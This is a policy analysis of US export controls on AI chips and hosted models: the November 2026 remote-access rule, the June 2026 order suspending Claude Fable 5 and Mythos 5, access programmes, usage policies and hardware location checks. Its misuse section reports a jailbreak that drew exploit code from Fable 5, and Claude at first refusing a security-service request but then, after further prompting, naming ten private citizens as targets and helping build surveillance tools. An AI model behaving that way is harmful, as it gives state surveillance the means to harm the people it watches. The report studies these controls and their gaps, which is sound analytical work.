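Until November 2026, a company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in a Malaysian data centre even when shipping the same chips to Shanghai required a licence.

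The new control on data centres applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP (total processing performance) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and the threshold applies to the combined total for all the chips. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

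Suppose a Kenyan company orders 2,000 H100s for a data centre near Nairobi. Kenya is not on the list of controlled destinations, so the order needs no licence on that ground. But the American seller has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a restricted use.

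The Kenyan company gives satisfactory answers and receives its chips. A year later, a Chinese AI developer offers to rent 1,000 of them. The Kenyan company needs permission from BIS, even though the chips won't move, because BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that this duty falls on whoever has the hardware, including an operator that played no part in importing it.

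BIS tried to prevent several obvious ways around the threshold. The Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting 500 chips at each of two sites that work as a single system, because BIS counts such "linked data centers" together. It also cannot use a Singaporean middleman to train a model on its behalf, because indirect access counts too. Mixing controlled American chips into a foreign-made product does not help either, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content is not available to someone who knows about the restricted use.

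American companies that run data centres abroad have no general exemption from this control. The main exception covers computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as software that suggests products to shoppers or ranks social media posts. It applies only if the arrangement is reported to BIS first and the system does not generate text, images, audio, video or software.

A data centre that was already giving these companies a "significant volume" of computing power has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule does not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to expect anything above 12 million TPP to count. Legal 500 notes that it is also unclear what will happen if a data centre applies in time but does not get a licence within the 90 days.

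One advantage of the control for states with weak regulators is that private companies do most of the checking. Kenya, for example, does not need an efficient ministry to inspect the data centre, because the seller has its own reasons to demand the information. But the seller still relies on documents. If the local company register does not record true owners, a data centre may struggle to find out who really owns a customer, and a dishonest one can easily claim that it tried.

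### How much is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Roughly 750 H100s would therefore reach the threshold of 12 million TPP. The H200 has more memory but the same computing power, so it would take the same number of H200s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it would take around 330 of them.

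WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule allowed companies to export more than twice as much in small orders without a licence. For training a frontier model, it is indeed low. If 750 H100s ran for a year at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ calculations:

750 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴

China's draft export rules would cover models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train. Training one at this rate would take more than ten years.

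The threshold is very high compared with the computing power needed to run a finished model. The two eight-chip servers that can hold Kimi K3 have a combined 250,000 TPP or so, which is 2 percent of the threshold. The 64 chips that Moonshot reportedly recommends come to about 8 percent. A security agency in an embargoed state could rent either amount from a large foreign data centre without reaching the threshold. It could then use the model to sort intercepted messages, write propaganda or look for flaws in an opposition party's website.

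An older control may cover some of these small uses. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips "for" an entity based in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. BIS explained in the new rule that this includes cases where such an entity remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, an exporter would need a licence to install two servers across the border for a single South Sudanese ministry. The older control would not apply if the same ministry rented sixteen chips in a data centre with thousands of other customers.

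BIS also says that the older control has always worked this way, and it advises companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's claims about earlier data-centre deals significant but contestable.

The threshold could occasionally affect a small user unintentionally. BIS appears to add up the computing power that a data centre provides to all its D:5 and Macau customers. If Chinese companies are already using 11.9 million TPP there, a ministry that rents sixteen chips would take the total over the limit. Some data centres may turn away every customer from a D:5 country, including a Haitian hospital, because the revenue would not justify the paperwork.

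BIS has not made it entirely clear whether a ministry counts. Its summary of the rule refers to "companies" based in D:5 countries, but its detailed explanation refers to an "entity" based there. A ministry is an entity in the ordinary sense, but few people would call it a company. Law firms' summaries use both words. A careful data centre operator would assume that ministries count until BIS says otherwise. Chips shipped to a D:5 country need a licence whoever the buyer is, so the question does not affect them.

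### Four buyers compared

The rules produce some surprising results when applied to particular buyers:

| Buyer | Buying advanced chips | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry in South Sudan | Needs a licence, which BIS would normally refuse | Can probably rent a small number of chips in a large foreign data centre |
| Malaysian-owned data centre | Needs a licence, decided case by case | Needs another licence to give D:5 or Macau companies more than 12 million TPP |
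| Kenyan ministry | Needs no licence on the basis of destination alone | The seller must still check the customers if the ministry plans to rent out computing power |
| Brazilian university | Needs a licence, decided case by case | Can rent from an American company's data centre in Brazil |

The South Sudanese ministry faces the strictest rule, and its reason for buying may make little difference. A plan to predict floods would start with the same presumption of refusal as a plan to track journalists. BIS can still grant a licence if the applicant persuades it to.

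The Malaysian data centre's operator will probably have the most paperwork, because it has to obtain a licence for its own chips and then keep track of who uses them. A competitor with an American parent would not need the licence but would still have to keep track of its users.

A Brazilian university that wants one server for cancer research needs a US licence, while a Kenyan interior ministry that wants fifty for surveillance generally does not. This difference is hard to justify as a way of preventing local misuse. Uganda's police generally don't need a licence either, unless the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts them on the Entity List.

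This makes more sense if the aim is to keep chips from reaching China. A smuggler needs suppliers, freight companies and data centres that can handle large orders without attracting attention, and Kenya has had far fewer of these than Malaysia. That could change if smugglers move. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser, so Kenya could lose its freedom to buy.

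### What is known about diversion

The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody knows the true number, and researchers have to piece together an estimate from court cases, advertisements and interviews with traders.

Court cases show the method more clearly. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly used a Florida company that called itself a real-estate business, and got about 400 A100 chips, an older type, to China before the authorities disrupted later shipments of H100s and H200s. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with lying to suppliers about who would use about $390 million worth of servers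 that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers went on to Malaysia, but it was not clear whether they stayed there.

These cases help to explain why Singapore is on the list, although its courts and customs service are among the most capable in the world. The list therefore cannot simply be a ranking of weak states. A busy port with many trading companies and data centres can be a diversion risk even with excellent officials, while a country with a poor customs service and little trade may attract few smugglers until larger hubs become too difficult to use.

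Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of advanced American AI chips. This could help with licence applications, because BIS says it will weigh how well each of the five countries controls exports and cooperates with BIS on enforcement. These criteria are close to the legal test of state capacity that the Commerce Department proposed in 2007 and never finalised. But BIS has not published a score or a passing mark, so a government cannot tell exactly which improvements would get it off the list. A government may also earn more credit for a new law than for catching smugglers, because outsiders can check a law more easily.

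BIS has threatened governments as well as companies. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. "Tolerate" suggests a choice, but it can be hard for US officials to distinguish a customs service that deliberately ignores evasion from one that cannot recognise an AI server. Punishing the second kind would give it a stronger reason to improve, but would not provide the inspectors or training it lacks.

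BIS also has limited capacity to enforce the controls. In 2025, it reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Large companies are the easiest to punish because they have money and a reputation to lose. In June 2026, BIS announced that the German engineering company Bosch would pay $36 million for violations involving shipments to Huawei. A trading company with one employee and a rented address, however, can close before an investigator arrives. BIS has also acted against a large Nvidia customer, listing Megaspeed five days after the new rule took effect, but a listing can only stop future sales.

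### Bills in Congress

The most relevant bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clearer power over rented computing. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, as Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the November rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, and then claimed much of the same authority without one. A data centre challenging the rule in court could cite that history against BIS.

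BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for a regulation that BIS has to enforce. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, foreign buyers have some reason to expect further changes.

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have security features, including a way to check their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's main trade group, opposes it. The group says its members support action against chip diversion but cannot accept a general requirement for new and untested mechanisms, which could reduce foreign trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). A third bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress block some chip sales to China and other adversaries, much as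 it can block arms sales. A House committee approved it in January 2026.

If any of these three bills has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again in the next one. None of them is mainly about governments that would use AI against their own people.

### The programme that promotes sales

The Commerce Department restricts some chip exports through BIS, but it also promotes chip exports through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The government can support the chosen packages with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees.

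The programme is meant to make other countries depend on American rather than Chinese technology. The companies would still have to comply with export controls, so a South Sudanese ministry would still need a licence. A Kenyan ministry, which generally needs no licence for chips, could benefit much more.

American companies that maintained such a package or hosted its models would keep some influence over its use. But the order requires only that proposals comply with US export controls, investment rules and policies on end users. It does not require companies to assess whether the buyer's courts could stop its police from misusing the system. The Commerce Department could add that requirement when it chooses which packages to support, though some buyers might then turn to Chinese suppliers.

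## Who can be cut off from the most capable models?

An American developer can cut off any foreign customer of a model that it hosts, and in June 2026 the US government ordered one developer to cut off all of them. A cutoff can take effect within hours, whereas chips in a foreign data centre keep working after the licences stop. Most states with limited capacity, however, had no access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities, because developers and officials in Washington gave those models to American organisations and close US partners first.

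### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had filters to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted organisations for cyber defence.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that BIS normally uses for chip exports. The letter forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States,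 including Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. If Anthropic had been able to identify American users, it could have kept serving them.

Even a passport check would not have solved the problem. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States. A French engineer with a green card could therefore have used Fable 5 in California, but a French colleague on a work visa could not. Many people also use a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that internal tools and automated agents can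 send requests to a restricted model without anyone logging in to it. Anthropic may then know which company holds the account but not who is behind each request.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

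On 30 June, another letter ended the licence requirement for both models. Based on a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

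| Date in 2026 | Licence requirement | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | The public | A few vetted organisations |
| 12 June | For every foreign national | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Lifted for Mythos 5 for listed organisations | No customers | More than 100 US institutions, once Anthropic restored their access |
| 1 July | None | The public | A set of US organisations |

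The last row shows that a foreign organisation could have a legal right to receive a model and still not get it. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when other American and foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

### What the letters show and what people claim

The letters are good evidence of who needed a licence, what legal grounds Commerce cited and when the requirement ended. Commerce did not explain the danger in the first letter, so the letters are poor evidence of why it acted.

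Most of the public explanation comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, all the other models, including its own older ones and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

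Officials described a more serious problem. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest from an Australian security institute, reports that the White House adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak exposed Mythos's hacking abilities, and that officials issued the order only after asking Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

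Both sides had reasons to present the flaw as they did. Anthropic wanted to sell the model again, and the government had to justify an order that had shut down a widely used product. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's CAISI tested both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the department's own testers rated Fable 5's defences more highly than the order suggests.

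The jailbreak may not have been the only concern. Semafor reported that US officials worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Washington may therefore distrust some companies even in allied countries.

### Why the legal basis was unusual

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The second is a provision of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

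The letter applied to foreigners from every country, although the military-intelligence rule covers only a defined set of countries. A nurse in Canada, for example, needed a licence to use Fable 5 because a Russian intelligence officer might misuse it. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave some factual support for a concern about military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide requirement.

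The letter also treated the use of a hosted model as an export. BIS's older advice suggested that providing a cloud service is not an export, at least where the provider transfers no technology or source code. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, and Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic has released the model's technology to that user.

Commerce's best reply may be that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct human-readable source code from it, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive for a foreign engineer in California but less directly relevant to a user in Kampala,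 because sending object code abroad can count as an export. Even so, Anthropic does not send the user in Kampala any part of the model.

Another theory would treat some of the model's answers as the controlled technology. For example, detailed instructions for building a controlled item might qualify even if a model wrote them. This theory would support a narrow rule against giving certain answers to certain people. It would not easily support the June letter, which covered whole models and did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone build.

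On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the Act's requirements for interagency review and public notice (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office). Kessler later testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Because Commerce lifted the order a week later, the courts may never decide whether using a hosted model is an export.

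### The former control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled where developers could send a model's weights, the files that make up the model, but not who could use the model over the internet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the weights of the most advanced American models to be stored abroad only under strict security. It argued that this always carried some risk of theft or diversion, even in an allied country with strong export controls.

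According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule covered models whose training took at least 10²⁶ calculations and whose developers had not published the weights. Exporting those weights would have required a licence for every destination. BIS would normally have refused applications for all destinations except the eighteen close US partners. Even in those partner countries, it would have treated companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 more strictly.

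Suppose an American developer had wanted to install a covered model in a Kenyan company's data centre to give hospitals in Nairobi faster service. BIS would normally have refused a licence. The hospitals could still have used the model from a data centre in Ireland, one of the eighteen partners, because the weights would have stayed there.

King & Spalding explains that the rule also covered model weights produced abroad with advanced chips made using US technology or equipment. A French company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris might therefore have needed American permission to install it in Kenya.

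Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models trained with less computing power than the most heavily trained open model. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, an American closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have needed a licence. There was little point in restricting a model if a buyer could download a better one, though the number of calculations is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

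When BIS issued the rule, it believed no existing model met the criteria. BIS removed the control on weights in November 2026, before exporters ever had to comply with it.

This control would probably have done little to prevent misuse by a limited-capacity state's own government. Developers of closed models rarely give such governments their weights, and an interior ministry could have kept using hosted models without a licence. The main effect would have been to keep model weights out of data centres that hackers could break into, which is a sensible precaution in a country with weak cyber defences.

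### What power remains

The United States can still restrict access to models after the end of the June order and the removal of the weights classification, because Commerce can send another letter. Kessler told Congress in July that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if companies don't follow the process in a presidential order of 2 June 2026. Under that process, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

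The government may be able to restrict access without a letter. According to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI delayed the full public release of GPT-5.6 in June at officials' request, and at first gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners whose details it had shared with the officials. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight has good reason to agree to such a request.

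Export controls still partly cover closed weights. The weights probably count as technology under the EAR, so a developer would need a licence to send them to, for instance, a company on the Entity List. BIS could also write a new public control for models above some technical threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that developers would then at least know what level of ability worries the government.

The November rule on rented computing power can affect hosted models too. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule requires a licence when someone uses remote computing power to supply models to organisations from D:5 countries. A small security agency would stay well below the rule's threshold. The rule applies to exported chips, so it apparently would not affect a model running in Virginia.

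Financial sanctions are another possible route, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law behind many sanctions protects the exchange of "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review notes that a model's answers might qualify. The Treasury would therefore face legal problems of its own if it tried to cut a country off from chatbots.

### How developers choose countries

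Developers restricted access by country long before the June order. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and both have left out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Kenya and Uganda were on both lists in 2025. A listing shows that a company is willing to do business in a country, but the company may not have examined how the police there behave.

Providers apply a country list by checking evidence of a customer's location, such as their internet address, phone number and payment card. A customer can hide their internet address by routing traffic through another country, and can get a foreign phone number and payment card from a contact abroad. This is usually easier for an intelligence service than for a rural clinic, so a country-wide ban may block the clinic more reliably.

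Companies also restrict access based on ownership. In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations more than 50 percent owned by companies from unsupported countries, wherever those organisations operate. A Chinese telecoms company's subsidiary in Nairobi therefore may not use Claude, although an independent Kenyan competitor may. BIS has suspended its similar 50 percent rule for the Entity List, but the suspension does not affect restrictions in a company's own terms.

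Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a person's government-issued ID before they can use some of its advanced models. This can work well against ordinary fraudsters, but it works less well against an interior ministry, which may issue the IDs and could give its officers genuine documents in false names.

For models with strong hacking abilities, developers have gone beyond these checks and chosen customers individually. This way they don't have to identify every bad user, but they exclude a great many harmless ones.

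### Project Glasswing

Anthropic shares its strongest cyber models through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the company did not release to the public. Information Age reports that the governments of the United States and Britain received access first, along with about 50 companies and organisations, most of them American. In early June, Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 organisations and added fifteen countries.

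Anthropic confirmed that Australia was one of the fifteen but didn't name the others. Press reports named eleven more: France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. The World Bank classifies India as lower-middle-income and the other eleven named countries as high-income. None of the twelve is in Africa or Latin America. Even if all three unnamed countries were low-income, they would make up only a fifth of the new countries.

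Countries outside the programme can still benefit from it. Anthropic said that partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations use around the world. If one of them fixes a flaw in a hospital database, a clinic in Malawi that installs the update becomes safer without using Mythos itself.

There is also a reasonable argument for starting with capable organisations. A country without an active incident response team may have nobody to check what the model finds and repair the systems, and its copy of the findings might be easier to steal. But this argument supports training a team or lending one, as well as leaving the country out. It also doesn't explain every choice, since access seems to have depended partly on diplomacy.

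Anthropic at first denied European Union regulators access to Mythos, while OpenAI said it would give the EU access to its latest model, according to Semafor. The June expansion of access to Mythos then reportedly included the EU's cybersecurity agency. Three Japanese banks reportedly received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests that the meeting helped, but does not prove it. Few limited-capacity states could get a similar meeting, or would be as attractive to a competing developer as the EU.

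### "Trusted partners"

Soon after the June order, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" framework that would give allies access to advanced American models, mainly for cybersecurity. ASPI also reports that the Trump administration did not plan to exempt G7 allies from the order itself, which stopped their access. The British government denied reports that it had asked for an exemption.

A trusted-partner arrangement could admit US allies, or it could admit organisations that protect the model and control its use well. A limited-capacity state could do little to join the first kind, but a central bank or hospital network in a poor country might qualify for the second even if its government as a whole would not. The 26 June letter is closer to the second kind because it approved particular organisations, although they were American.

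### Could an order target one government?

An order against a single government would be much easier to carry out than the June order, because Anthropic would not need to know every user's nationality. If the target were South Sudan's security service, the company could look for accounts with official email addresses, government payment details or traffic from the service's networks, and close them without affecting other users.

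Commerce can already write such an order as an "is informed" letter. These letters normally concern specific foreign companies or organisations, as Just Security explains, and the 26 June letter came with a list of named bodies. A list of users to exclude could work the same way. The order would also have to bind Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud businesses sell access to Anthropic's models too.

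Blocking a whole country would not require a worldwide shutdown, but it would also cut off hospitals, schools and the government's critics. The security service would probably try to regain access through a contractor or officers' private accounts, and the provider could detect this only by monitoring how people use the model.

The legal grounds for the June order would be hard to reuse against many of the governments at issue here. Uganda is not on the military-intelligence rule's country list, and a police unit that tracks protesters is not obviously a military-intelligence user. Commerce could put the police on the Entity List for human-rights abuses, as it did with Chinese police in Xinjiang, but it would still have to argue that answering their questions over the internet is an export.

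A developer can close an account under its own terms without a government order, so an order matters most when the developer wants to keep the customer. A ministry cut off either way could still turn to a Chinese provider or an open model.

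## Can use be controlled after access is granted?

A supplier can control how a government uses AI only while it holds something the government needs. Control is strongest with a hosted model, whose provider can refuse a request in seconds and close an account the same day. Control is weaker with rented or exported chips, and the supplier has almost none once a government runs a downloaded model on its own hardware.

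### How a provider controls a hosted model

The provider sets terms of use and can check who a new customer is and what they plan to do. Once the customer starts using the model, it may refuse harmful requests. Separate software, called a classifier, scans requests and answers for signs of forbidden use. It can block an answer or flag the account for a human investigator, who reads more of the account's history and looks for other accounts with the same payment details or network addresses. The provider can then close all the linked accounts.

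A provider can rarely tell what a request is for from that request alone. "Sort these 400 phone numbers by who calls whom" could come from a benefit-fraud office or from a unit trying to identify a journalist's sources. A longer record of a customer's requests makes their purpose easier to judge, but some business customers negotiate contracts under which the provider keeps no such record.

Customers who reach a model through another company's software are harder still to monitor. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) explains that Anthropic's latest policy also covers these end users, so a software company can break the rules because of what its customers do. OpenAI requires companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models.

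### What the rules forbid governments to do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require the company's approval for any national security, police or intelligence use. They also forbid customers to compile profiles of people's private information without permission, build face-recognition databases without consent, or identify people in public spaces in real time by their faces or other biometric data. A ministry may not automate high-stakes decisions about migration or essential services without human review.

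Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, it prohibits tracking people without consent, recommending whom the police should investigate or charge, and building or improving surveillance tools. It still permits fraud monitoring, which governments do routinely and can easily use to disguise surveillance. Anthropic's earlier *Updating our Usage Policy* barred customers in every country the company serves from using its products to find content for a government to censor.

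### What the companies have caught

Mali provides the best public test of these controls in a state with weak institutions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can recognise a speaker's voice across SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the part that writes the dossiers.

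Anthropic disrupted the work, but the platform ran on other models hosted at the customer's own site. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the government deployed it with those models. Closing the account therefore stopped Claude from helping with development but did not shut down the finished system. The case is also unusually direct evidence that AI can replace scarce experts, since one consultant did work that would normally take a team of engineers.

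Providers can sometimes see a harmful project before anyone else does. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was being used to build a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was not yet operational. Anthropic, quoted by the Florida radio station WDBO, said that social media companies can detect an influence operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see it "while the operation is still being built".

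The model's refusals are less dependable. A user Anthropic linked to China's municipal security services asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In a related case, it complied over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic also banned 16 accounts linked to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Claude had refused their explicit requests for profiling but helped with many of their surveillance tools. One tool, a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times utility, was already collecting people's identities from social networks.

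Anthropic doesn't serve China or Iran, so these users had already got around its country restrictions. None of the surveillance cases involved its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. Denying a security service the newest model would therefore not have prevented these cases.

These reports show that providers catch some government misuse, but they don't show what share, because Anthropic can't count the cases it missed. Providers also can't track a project once it leaves their systems. Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT* describes a user who planned a tool for searching social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI banned the account but could not verify whether any Chinese government body used the tool. A ban can also push users towards systems that nobody monitors. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head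 of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards became too troublesome.

### Exceptions for government customers

Both companies relax some rules for governments they trust. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (March 2026) says the company may allow carefully selected agencies uses such as foreign intelligence analysis. It keeps the bans on domestic surveillance, censorship and disinformation in place for these agencies. Anthropic considers an agency's legal powers, its safeguards against misuse, its willingness to keep talking to the company, and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces.

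OpenAI also grants exceptions case by case. Its contract with the US Department of War permits "all lawful purposes", alongside what OpenAI calls three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. A lawful-purposes clause gives less protection where the government can rewrite the law at will. Even a good law may not help. Mali's law required a court order, but enforcing that requirement would have taken someone independent of the intelligence service.

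In its principles for national security work, OpenAI says it is not the right institution to oversee governments. It wants legislators, courts and auditors to do this, with additional tools such as audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk justifies them. It also says it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use".

Taken literally, that would exclude the security services of many limited-capacity states, because the lack of an overseer is what makes those states risky. But according to the principles, careful engagement can also sometimes help an agency develop better oversight, even in sensitive settings where OpenAI itself can see little. OpenAI could therefore cite the principles either to grant or to refuse a particular ministry access. It expects its decisions to form a kind of case law, but it promises to share those precedents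 only within the company.

### Rented compute, exported chips and downloaded weights

The operator of a data centre can easily see a customer's use rise from 16 chips to 2,000. But the operator can't see a change in what the customer asks a model without inspecting the customer's data, which contracts often forbid and encryption can prevent. The ownership checks in the November 2026 rule give an operator more information about who its customers are, but not about what they do.

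Licences for exported chips can impose conditions on the recipient. Some of the most detailed are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers sales of chips such as the H200 to China and Macau. The recipient must secure the site, screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent American laboratory must confirm what the chips can do before they are exported. The exporter must also list any remote users from eight places, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

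These conditions govern who gets computing power and how much. BIS's summary of them includes no duty to report what an approved user later does with a model.

Once a model's weights have been downloaded, there is no account to close, and export authorities have trouble detecting the transfer. SIPRI explains that authorities have to rely on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics to detect and prove violations. An audit may work on a European company that emailed a controlled model abroad, but it doesn't help against a foreign ministry that downloaded a public file.

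### Could the chip report on its user?

Since chips are the hardest part of an AI system to copy, several proposals would make the hardware itself provide evidence. The simplest is a location check, which works in three steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

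Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a request is sent, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't easily make it seem closer.

If a chip replied to a check from Nairobi within 10 milliseconds, the check could confirm that the chip was not in Shanghai. It could not confirm that the chip was still in Kenya, because Juba, the capital of South Sudan, is only about 900 kilometres away. A faster reply would narrow the possible area. A missing reply is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that smugglers have disconnected the chip or that there has been another power cut.

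This technology exists, at least in a basic form. By December 2025, Nvidia had built software that customers could choose to install to estimate a chip's location from such delays. The Chip Security Act would make some kind of location check compulsory. But a chip in the ministry's own basement would pass the check even if it were being used to track journalists.

A signed usage report would give a verifier more information. A protected part of the chip would record the number of calculations, the number of connected chips and a digital fingerprint of the software. It would sign the record so that the verifier could detect any alteration. Nvidia's H100 can already sign statements about its identity and the state of its built-in software, mainly so that customers can trust the machine they are renting. Regular reports to a foreign regulator would be a new use of that ability.

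Such reports could reveal a large training run, but they would probably not show that a ministry had switched a model from writing tax letters to compiling dossiers, because the software and the workload could look identical. Reports detailed enough to show the difference would also expose taxpayers' letters or patients' records to the foreign verifier.

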